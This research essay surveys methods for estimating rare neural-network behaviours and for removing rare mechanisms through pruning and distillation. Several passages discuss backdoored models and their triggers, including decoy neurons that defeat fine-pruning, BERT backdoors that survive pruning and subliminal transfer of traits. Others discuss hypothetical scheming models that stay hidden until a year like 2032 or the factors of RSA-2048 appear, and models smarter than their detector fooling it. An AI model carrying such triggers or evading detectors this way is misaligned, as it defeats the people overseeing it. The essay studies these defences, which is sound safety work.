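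A covariance of this size could easily arise from a shared cause. Suppose C and D occur only in texts about politics, which make up one input in 11, and are independent of each other within those texts. Each then occurs in 11 of every 1,000 political texts, so both occur in (1/11) × (11/1,000)² = 11 inputs in a million. If the network has a politics feature that feeds both C and D, a researcher can find the link in the weights and correct the estimate with a few thousand more samples. But if the link exists only in what people write, it may not be detectable in the weights.

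### Tests on small language models

Wu and Hilton compared several estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight simple input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, and drew each token (a word or part of a word) independently. The rare event was the model giving its highest score to a particular token. For most combinations of model and distribution, they chose 256 such tokens, with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs, so naive sampling would almost never have produced the event.

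Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution that makes the target token more common, then weights each input to correct for the change. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the original counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. One version raises the probability of each input token according to how much that token tends to raise the target's score. Another takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

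Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of a rare event from the model's activations on ordinary inputs, without searching for inputs that cause the event. The main version, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's last activations and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. One part lies along a single direction that matters for the target token, and the other contains everything else. The method treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then uses sorting to count how many would produce the target without checking them all. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

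Wu and Hilton measured errors with the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, then

loss = r − ln r − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0, a tenfold overestimate 1.4 and a tenfold underestimate 6.7. The average losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
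| Importance sampling, one token at a time | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents naive sampling. Every method beat it on average, and both kinds of importance sampling beat activation extrapolation. The random walk had the clearest lead on the largest model. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models depending more on interactions between tokens. But the ranking varied between distributions. On the four-layer model, the random walk scored 0.55 and quadratic logit decomposition scored 2.39 on prompts that match letters with words. On Spanish text, the random walk scored 2.19 and the decomposition scored 1.77.

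Quadratic logit decomposition also needs less compute than the table suggests, because it uses the same 65,536 runs for every target token, while importance sampling needs new runs for each. But when Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, its loss levelled off at a higher value than importance sampling's. They conclude that the method is limited by its assumption of independence rather than by the number of samples.

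The comparison depends partly on the scoring. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula they had fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They designed a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They scored the unadjusted estimates and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, because it had found no input that produced them. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for those tokens.

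Parulekar and Liu also tested a method that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with simulated activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. If it keeps half each round, thirty rounds reach an event with a probability of about one in a billion. When the loss weighted over- and underestimates about equally, this method had a lower loss than quadratic logit decomposition on the one- and four-layer models, and the two were nearly tied on the two-layer model. When the loss weighted underestimates much more heavily, the decomposition did better because its overestimates avoided the largest penalties.

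Their method still has the independence problem, because it draws simulated activations from a fitted distribution that treats the coordinates as independent after removing their correlations. Parulekar and Liu attribute some of its severe underestimates to a mismatch between this distribution and the real activations.

Matolcsi likes Wu and Hilton's paper but counts it as a negative result for ARC's approach, because the method that presumes independence did worse than importance sampling. In a 2025 talk, Hilton agreed that black-box methods, which don't analyse a model's internals, currently perform better. But he emphasised that quadratic logit decomposition still improved significantly on naive sampling, and that the methods ARC hopes for would use the intermediate layers as well as the last one. So the experiment is good evidence against this method but only a weak test of the idea that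 knowing a model's mechanisms helps. The black-box methods also used some information about the internals, in the form of gradients.

The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* argues for continuing to look for methods that don't search for inputs, partly because the search can fail. It gives the example of a model that outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that hash as zero. Treating the hash as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

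The second reason is that ARC plans to train models to lower their estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. Training against an estimate that doesn't rely on finding bad inputs might also reduce failures that no search can find.

### Following a distribution through the layers

Since those experiments, ARC has mostly studied simpler networks, where it can calculate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. Its main method, cumulant propagation, comes from the 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues that proposed the presumption of independence.

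Cumulants are numbers that summarise a joint distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants describe patterns that these miss. For example, suppose a and b are independent random bits, and c is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Any two of the three bits are independent, so an estimate from means and covariances would give a 1/8 chance that all three are 1. The three bits are never all 1, and a third-order cumulant of −1/8 accounts for the difference.

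The networks in question are MLPs with random weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies ReLU. Cumulant propagation works through such a network as follows:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. If the inputs are independent and follow a standard bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
2. Update the cumulants for the matrix multiplication. This step introduces no new error. Each new mean is a weighted sum of the old means, each new covariance uses two copies of the weights, and each new third-order cumulant uses three.
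3. Update the cumulants for ReLU. No finite list of cumulants determines the result exactly, so the algorithm approximates ReLU with polynomials and drops the smaller terms.
4. Repeat the two updates for each layer, then report the estimated mean of the output.

The algorithm can't keep every cumulant, so it has to stop at some order. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means and about 33,000 variances and covariances, but about 2.8 million third-order cumulants and 183 million fourth-order ones.

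An estimate that uses only the mean and variance can miss the rare mechanisms that matter here. A neuron that computes ReLU(C + D − 1) outputs 1 when C and D are both 1, and 0 otherwise. In the toy model, where C and D are independent, its true average is one in a million. Its input before ReLU has a mean of −0.998 and a standard deviation of about 0.045. If we assume a bell curve with these values, zero is more than 22 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated chance that the neuron activates is less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The error comes from using a bell curve to describe something that is nearly always 0 and very occasionally 1, not from missing a link between C and D.

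Random wide networks are much easier. Each neuron adds up many small contributions, so the distribution of its input is close to a bell curve, and the covariances between different neurons are small. Low-order cumulants therefore contain most of the relevant information. But a neuron's covariance with itself is not small, so the algorithm must separately treat terms in which the same neuron appears more than once.

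### Results for random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, proved that cumulant propagation can match the accuracy of random sampling with less computation. For a network with n neurons per layer, reaching a mean squared error of about ε² takes computation proportional to n²/ε² with sampling and n/ε² with the best version of cumulant propagation. The proof covers random networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, in the limit of large width, and applies only when the target error is fairly small.

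Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, its best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did for the same amount of computation. With four layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

Truncation errors build up as the network gets deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error divided by the output variance is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width of the network, and K is the highest order the algorithm tracks. At fourth order, going from two layers to eight would multiply this bound by 4⁴ = 256. For sampling, the same ratio depends only on the number of samples. Making the network wider should restore the advantage of cumulant propagation,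 but nobody knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling in very deep random networks.

Cumulant propagation also did well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the neuron's input exceeded 3, and estimated how often it did, using computation comparable to 5,695 random runs. With that much computation, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for events about 100 times rarer, roughly one in 570,000. It beat all the other methods they tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

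But these rare events differ from the toy model's. A neuron in a random network exceeds 3 when many ordinary contributions happen to add up, and a slightly corrected bell curve describes such sums well. The network is untrained, so no neuron has learned to respond specifically to C and D together. The experiment shows that an estimate can extend far beyond the available samples when the distribution has a simple shape, but it doesn't test whether the method can find a specific rare mechanism.

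The method's obvious weakness was deep networks, and in May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on the method. Entrants submit an algorithm that takes a network's weights and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* set the initial networks at 256 neurons per layer and eight hidden layers, around the depth where cumulant propagation had begun to be outperformed.

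According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the initial budget was about 34 billion arithmetic operations per network, enough for roughly 32,000 random runs. The score is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, and the reward for saving computation is capped. The planned prizes total $100,000, including $20,000 for the best algorithmic contribution. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, and can have language models write their code. ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

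In the first phase, however, one entrant ended up with a method that treats the first layer analytically but still relies on random samples. The entrant's best fully analytic attempt had a mean squared error about 17 times as large, and adding fourth-order cumulants barely helped. Language models did almost all of the research. A language model also wrote the account of these figures, which includes a warning to treat them as unverified. The figures come from one entrant's attempts, so they don't establish the limits of analytic methods. The contest closed to entries on 19 September, and AIcrowd scheduled the results for 1 October, after a final run on networks that no entrant had seen.

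### Why ARC expects this to work for trained networks

ARC's wider hope rests on the matching sampling principle, its conjecture that, with the right explanation of a network, a mechanistic estimate can always be at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of compute. ARC's argument for the principle starts with a logical circuit that takes 100 input bits. A simple calculation predicts that the circuit outputs 1 for 50% of inputs, but the true figure is 49%, a gap too large to be a coincidence. Sampling can detect the gap with about 10,000 runs. ARC argues that something about the circuit must cause the gap, and that an explanation could identify the cause. If, for example, several gates share inputs, the estimation algorithm can correct for that without running the circuit.

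Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to return 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then identify the ten bits, and the algorithm can check the combinations one by one. If it has time for only 512 of them, it should treat the rest as evenly split, which gives a somewhat smaller error than 512 random samples. This example shows why ARC claims only to match sampling in general. An explanation can't save much work where the details are effectively random. Trained networks have much more structure, so ARC expects to do substantially better than sampling on them.

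So far, ARC has evidence for the principle for randomly generated problems, including wide random networks. It also reports a solution for the chance that a random point satisfies many random linear inequalities, and says it has extended the approach to random logical formulas and a calculation on random matrices.

Training removes the main reason for ignoring high-order cumulants. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights can vary freely, because some choices of those weights make high-order cumulants the largest ones. ARC is trying a different calculation that uses information recorded during training, and in 2025 it reported substantial progress but no complete solution.

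Wu and colleagues also tried using their estimates for training. They trained a student network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random network with 16, using the estimated average error instead of the error on sampled inputs. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate as the student network stopped being random. They propose dividing the weights into a structured part that training has selected and a random remainder, but leave the details to future work. ARC's attempts to explain the 432-parameter AlgZoo network show how hard it can be to find such structure.

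Ordinary training may never sample a dangerous but very rare event, in which case it can't teach the model to avoid it. Training that used a mechanistic estimate of the event's effect could do so without anyone ever seeing the event. This is the main practical reason to want such estimates, but the experiments with random networks don't yet show that this kind of training is possible.

### Which inputs does the probability describe?

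Every such estimate is for a particular distribution of inputs. The researchers chose a simple one for the random-network experiments, but for a deployed chatbot the relevant distribution is whatever its users send, which nobody can specify.

Matolcsi imagines an explanation that a model misbehaves only if a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once. Suppose that each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the three are independent, the chance of all three together is (2/10,000)³, or about one in 125 billion. But unkind prompts may well tend to be untrue too, which could make the real probability vastly higher. As with the texts about politics, the link might exist only in what people write, in which case no analysis of the weights would reveal it.

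According to Matolcsi, ARC answers that an estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. If the model has learned that unkindness and untruthfulness go together, its weights contain that link, and an explanation should capture it. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but doubts it would help predict ordinary misbehaviour, since a model usually has no knowledge of how often users will provoke it. He also finds the notion of a model's knowledge as unclear as the notion of what a model understands.

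One possible meaning is the probability that a scheming model assigns to seeing its signal to act. Knowing it would be useful, but Matolcsi considers finding it a problem of reading the model's beliefs, and he doesn't see how tracking distributions through the network would help.

Developers could also use the estimate only as a training signal. They would search for input distributions, which needn't match real use, where the estimated chance of catastrophe is high, then train the model to lower that estimate. Hilton illustrates this with the model that misbehaves once it believes the year is 2032. Testers may not be able to write a convincing news article from 2032, because they don't know who will be president. But they could randomise the president's name and other details, in the hope that some combination would convince the model. They might then detect the danger from the estimate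 even if nobody ever sampled that combination.

Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input that could occur in use. Such a distribution would also include many nonsensical inputs, on which even a harmless model might do something bad by chance, so they note that the definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough to rule out accidents. The detector that recognises catastrophes could also be wrong. ARC points out that a model smarter than its detector might find ways to fool it, in which case a low estimate would only mean that the detector rarely raises an alarm.

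Matolcsi thinks the training idea is promising, especially with simpler tools than ARC's, but he expects several difficulties. He thinks it would be very hard to describe a distribution in which every input is realistic. If the estimate is unreliable, training could also lower it without lowering the risk.

A scheming model might choose a trigger that no practical distribution includes. Matolcsi repeats Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor today. A distribution written in advance would give those factors an astronomically small probability, so the training signal would be too weak to distinguish from noise. ARC acknowledges the problem, and Matolcsi knows of no proposed solution.

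Hilton says that testers might be able to define a distribution, such as "inputs whose hash begins with many zeros", without producing any examples from it. They could similarly ask about inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048, but they would have to think of that signal first, and they would need an algorithm that can work from the definition.

The probability of a rare behaviour can be impossible to calculate even when the input distribution is precisely defined. Matolcsi imagines giving ChatGPT ten random dictionary words and asking for the probability that it writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". He doesn't believe anyone could estimate this reliably, because there are so many unlikely routes to that ending. If the model can search the web as it writes, the probability also depends on what it finds.

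### Forecasting from the failures that do appear

Other researchers estimate rare behaviour without explaining the model. In a 2025 paper on forecasting, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic use what Parulekar and Liu describe as elicitation probabilities. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single answer to it shows a certain behaviour. For most queries, this chance is very low. The researchers measure these probabilities on a modest set of queries, then use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to forecast the highest probabilities among many more queries.

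Here is an invented example. Suppose that tests on 100,000 queries give the first three rows of this table, and that the trend continues:

| Elicitation probability of at least | Share of queries |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 (forecast) | 1 in 10,000,000 |

A developer who expects a billion queries can then predict that about 100 of them will each have at least a 10% chance of producing the behaviour, even though the tests contained no such queries. Measuring such small probabilities doesn't always require millions of answers, because a language model assigns a probability to each successive token. The probability of one specific harmful text is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

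Angell and colleagues use importance sampling for individual queries. According to Parulekar and Liu, the method shifts a model's activations to make an unsafe version, samples harmful answers from that version, and reweights them to estimate how often the original model would give such answers. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for the original model to fail. It also covers whole answers, while the methods Wu and Hilton tested cover only a single token.

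Forecasting handles real inputs well because test queries drawn from actual use already contain the links between unkindness, untruthfulness and everything else, so nobody has to describe those links. But the forecast applies only to further queries from the same source, and it assumes that the trend continues beyond the test set. Parulekar and Liu regard forecasting as complementary to their work, since more accurate estimates of small elicitation probabilities could improve the forecast.

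Whether a forecast can anticipate a rare mechanism depends on what the mechanism does when its conditions are only partly met. Suppose the harmful behaviour requires both C and D, but C alone raises its probability from one in a trillion to one in 100 million. Test queries with C then give some warning, because their elicitation probabilities are unusually high. If C alone has no effect, as in the toy model, a test set in which C and D never occur together contains nothing to extrapolate from. The forecast would then miss the behaviour, even though the rule that produces it is present in the weights.

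## Can the omitted mechanisms simply be deleted?

If developers could remove everything that the training behaviour doesn't need, they wouldn't have to detect a rare mechanism or estimate how often it acts. They would explain the behaviour with a few mechanisms and delete the rest of the network. Circuit tests already do this temporarily by ablating everything outside a circuit. A permanent deletion would have to preserve every behaviour the developers want, not just the one a circuit explains.

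Deleting the omitted term from the toy model means replacing f with A + B. The mean squared difference between the two is only 0.0001 in training. Whether the replacement is an improvement depends on the right output when C and D coincide. If that output is A + B, the omitted term is a fault, and deleting it lowers the mean squared error from 25 to 0 after the earlier shift. The error instead rises from 0 to 25 if the right output is f. The training data contain almost no evidence about which output is right.

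### Pruning away a backdoor

Backdoors are the clearest test of deletion, because researchers know that the rare mechanism is harmful and can measure whether it is gone. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of trigger-containing inputs on which the attack works. The defender normally has only data without the trigger.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, reproduced three published attacks. In the first, a face-recognition network identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person the attacker has chosen. In the second, a noise pattern makes a speech network classify each spoken digit as the next one up. In the third, a sticky note on a traffic sign makes a network misclassify the sign. Earlier work had found that such triggers activate neurons that are dormant on clean inputs, which suggested a defence:

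1. Run the network on clean inputs and record each neuron's average activation.
2. Remove neurons from one late layer, starting with the least active.
3. Stop when accuracy on clean inputs has dropped by a chosen amount.
4. Fine-tune what remains, which means training it briefly on clean data.

When accuracy was allowed to fall by at most 4%, the first three steps alone cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The backdoors stopped working well once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't observe that point, so they have to use the accuracy limit to decide when to stop.

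An attacker who expects this defence can get round it. Liu and colleagues pruned a clean network, trained the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then put the pruned neurons back as decoys. A defender who prunes the least active neurons removes the decoys first. In face recognition, the backdoor began to fail only after accuracy on clean inputs had fallen below 23%. In speech recognition, cutting the attack's success rate to 13% reduced accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% when the attacker had not planned for pruning.

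Removing components fails whenever wanted and unwanted behaviour share them. For example, a backdoor can depend on how strongly a shared neuron fires, or it can work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate.

Fine-tuning helps with shared neurons, because clean inputs activate them and training can therefore change their weights. But it leaves dormant neurons almost untouched, so it often fails against an ordinary backdoor. Combining the two methods gave these attack success rates:

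| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary backdoor | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, shared neurons | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary backdoor | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech, shared neurons | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Signs, ordinary backdoor | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Signs, shared neurons | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most 0.2 percentage points and sometimes rose. The traffic-sign attack is harder to stop because any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the defence is guaranteed to work, because an attacker might find weights from which fine-tuning on clean data settles on a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor.

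### What later defences achieve

Pruning has been less effective against subtler triggers in text. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) tested six ways of removing attention heads from BERT, a small language model. An attacker had trained the model to label negative sentences as positive when a trigger was present. One trigger was an unusual sentence structure and the other was a biblical or poetic style. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model still mislabelled 41.7% of negative sentences with the first trigger and 35.4% with the second. The best pruning methods lowered these figures to 31.7% and 28.1%, with about 92% to 93% accuracy on clean text.

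Pruning may have contributed little to this. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate, with no pruning, gave 33.4% and 28.2%. A plausible reason is that the triggers may use heads that BERT also needs for processing sentence structure and style in ordinary text. Chapagain and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and some of the remaining errors may come from rewriting the sentences rather than from the backdoor.

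Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) instead removes the neurons most sensitive to a backdoor, which it finds by perturbing the model's weights, according to *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026). The defender still has to choose a threshold for removal.

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, show how much such choices can matter. They apply each defence to the poisoned model and to a twin trained the same way but with at most ten poisoned images. Since the twin has no working backdoor, any accuracy it loses is damage to ordinary abilities. With ANP, the twin lost 2.49 percentage points when the threshold was chosen by checking whether the attack still worked, which a real defender couldn't do. It lost 6.44 points when the threshold was chosen by a rule that didn't use this information.

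In the main comparison on small images, seven of eight defences lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth ruined the model. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it.

Some published results make removal look harmless, or even beneficial, for an unrelated reason. In the BackdoorBench benchmark, the training schedule for three of the sixteen attacks never lowers the learning rate, so the resulting models are undertrained and fine-tuning improves them whether or not they contain a backdoor. On the clean twin for one of these attacks, three defences that involve fine-tuning raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. When Xu and colleagues corrected only the schedule, the same defences lowered accuracy by an average of 0.78 points.

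### Damage that the average conceals

Even a small loss of average accuracy can be a large loss on a few kinds of input. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, studied pruning as a way of making networks smaller and cheaper. They removed the weights closest to zero over the course of training, and trained 30 networks at each level of pruning so that they could separate its effects from chance. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they found:

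| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes affected unevenly | Images whose usual label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

A class counts as affected unevenly if its accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. Some classes did better than average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains. The last column gives the number of test images for which the most common answer differed between the 30 pruned networks and the 30 unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, these images made up about a tenth of the test set.

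Not all of these changes are due to the loss of a mechanism. Merely storing the weights at lower precision, which left accuracy at 76.65%, changed the usual label of 2,019 images. Many of the roughly 2,000 images whose label changed under light pruning may therefore be borderline cases that almost any change to the network would relabel. The rise to more than 5,000 under heavy pruning is better evidence that pruning removes something the network needs.

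The affected images were also harder for unpruned networks, which classified only 39.8% of them correctly. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images, about half of them affected. Of the affected images, 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. But 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, so part of the capacity removed by pruning had gone into fitting bad labels.

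Pruned networks also did worse on altered photographs. At 90% pruning, accuracy relative to the unpruned network fell by 40% on images with one type of added noise, but by only 8% on images with changed brightness. This is what we would expect if pruning removed mechanisms that matter mainly on unusual inputs. However, the experiment didn't identify any such mechanism, it covered only image classifiers, and weights were pruned by size rather than by how often they matter.

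### Why a rare mechanism may be worth keeping

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason for these losses. By Feldman's informal definition, a training procedure memorises an example's label if the resulting model gets that example right but would probably have got it wrong if it had not been trained on it. Many datasets have a long tail, meaning a large number of very rare subtypes, and a model may have to memorise the few examples it sees of these to come close to the lowest achievable error.

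Suppose that 10% of inputs belong to 100,000 rare subtypes, each making up one input in a million. In a training set of a million examples, about 37% of these subtypes will appear exactly once, and those together account for about 3.7% of new inputs. If a model can only recognise such a subtype by memorising its one example, deleting any one of these memories lowers accuracy by 0.0001 percentage points, but deleting all of them lowers it by about 3.7 points.

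As in the vault example, rarity alone doesn't distinguish these memories from a harmful mechanism. The survey *SoK* (2023) describes a similar problem with ordinary errors. Models tend to memorise both mislabelled examples and useful rare ones, and you can't tell the two apart by how much training on an example changes the model's answer to that same example. The useful ones also help with some other input, but that input may not be in anyone's test set. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) points out that memorisation can also make a model worse if many labels are wrong.

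A memorised example may be useful beyond its own subtype. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that models can use what they have memorised about rare cases to handle new combinations of them. Suppose C and D in the toy model were two rare medical conditions instead of the two halves of a trigger. A model that had memorised how to treat each might respond sensibly to a patient with both, even if no such patient appeared in training. Pruning either memory would also remove the ability to handle the combination.

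### Training a new model on the old one's outputs

Developers can train a new network to imitate the original instead of cutting parts out of it. In this process, called distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's outputs. If the student starts from random weights, it inherits none of the teacher's components and has to learn its own. It should therefore not acquire a mechanism that never affects the outputs it is trained on.

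In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this on abilities they wanted to remove. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second one on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two gave nearly identical outputs. When they then trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it far faster, because its weights still held traces of the ability that had almost disappeared from its outputs.

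A student that started from random weights and imitated the same English-only model relearned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The researchers got similar results when they removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

In practice, no clean teacher exists. So Lee and colleagues first used standard methods to suppress the unwanted ability in the original model, and then distilled the suppressed model into a new one. The student again relearned the ability much more slowly than the suppressed model did. To save computation, they also tried starting the student from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

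starting weights = (1 − α) · suppressed weights + αβ · random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the scale of the noise. A larger α removed the ability more thoroughly, but the model then took longer to repair. At its strongest, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on filtered data, and it used 60% to 80% as much computation.

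The loss of general knowledge was more visible in a standard model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. The method made dangerous knowledge about biology and hacking harder to relearn, but it lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 4.88% on average. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too briefly, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data.

These experiments remove abilities that someone has already identified, and Korean wasn't rare, since it made up half of the training text. Developers couldn't first suppress a backdoor they didn't know about, so they would have to hope that its trigger never occurs in the text they use for distillation. If an attacker chose an obscure trigger, it probably wouldn't occur there, but distillation would also remove useful responses to equally obscure situations.

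### What can pass through the outputs

Distillation removes a mechanism only if the teacher's outputs don't convey it, and outputs can convey more than they appear to. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a model to love a particular animal or public figure, had it continue sequences of random numbers, and kept only the replies that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the sequences.

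In the most striking case, copies of Qwen2.5-7B named one politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for copies trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. Inspecting the data would probably not have revealed the trait. For one animal, a simple classifier could barely distinguish the two teachers' numbers, with an AUROC of 0.53. But the effect was uneven. Qwen became less likely to name some animals after training on the corresponding numbers, and another model, Ministral-8B, hardly changed.

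*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common shortcut that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The transfer was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on context. In one test with Qwen, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when it had the same standard instructions as in training, but in 13% without them. The untrained model's rate was 9%.

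*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in all eight of its new tasks, and reports a method that prevents it without harming task performance. These results don't contradict those of Nief and colleagues, since they also come from Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA.

The effect also seems to require related models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), none of three animal preferences passed in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, a model from another developer. A student with random weights should therefore be fairly safe from this kind of transfer. It is less clear that a damaged copy of the teacher would be safe, because it keeps part of the teacher's weights.

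A student can also pick up some of what its teacher memorised if it sees the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer, known as soft labels, instead of only the chosen answer. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained a small network to memorise points with random labels from three classes, then trained students on 60% of the points. Students that saw only the labels got about 30% of the remaining points right, roughly what guessing would give, while those that saw the teacher's probabilities got about 50%. The labels were random, so the students can't have worked them out from a pattern in the data.

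In Behrens and Zdeborová's arithmetic experiment, students recovered up to 100% of the memorised answers that were left out of their training data. Given enough of the teacher's probabilities, only one function fits them, and the student learns that function along with whatever the teacher memorised. This would be harmless in the toy model, because C and D have no effect unless they coincide. Behrens and Zdeborová didn't test backdoors, but if half of a real trigger slightly changed the teacher's probabilities, a student might learn part of the backdoor without ever being trained on the whole trigger.

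### When is deletion safer than keeping the leftover?

Pruning and distillation both select against what the available data rarely use, whether it is harmful or not. The choice therefore depends on what else would go. Suppose that a fraction h of the rare mechanisms are harmful. Each harmful one acts on a fraction q₁ of inputs in use and does damage H each time, while each useful one acts on a fraction q₂ and provides a benefit U. Deleting all of them is better than keeping them if

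h · q₁ · H > (1 − h) · q₂ · U

This condition doesn't depend on how often the mechanisms acted in training. If one mechanism in 1,000 is harmful and all of them act equally often in use, deleting them all is worthwhile only if the harmful one does about 1,000 times as much damage each time it acts as a useful one does good. If an attacker makes the harmful one act 1,000 times as often as the others, the damage it does each time needs to be only about as large as the good a useful one does.

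This favours deletion when a model comes from an untrusted source and performs a narrow task, especially if the developer has clean data covering the rare cases that matter and can pass anything else to a person. A network that reads printed digits can lose nearly everything it doesn't use on digits. The case for deletion is much weaker for a general assistant or a medical system, whose users will bring many problems that were each very rare in training. After deletion, such a model still gives an output based only on the common mechanisms, rather than declining to answer.

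Some rare mechanisms are safeguards. A model may have learned to refuse an uncommon but dangerous kind of request, or to suppress a rule of thumb where it fails, as the opposing heads in the indirect-object circuit seem to do. Deleting such a mechanism could cause the failure that the deletion was meant to prevent.

Developers can also keep the original model and use the reduced one alongside it. Hooker and colleagues suggest that people could find unusual examples to inspect by checking where pruned and unpruned networks disagree. In the toy model, these would be exactly the inputs on which C and D coincide.
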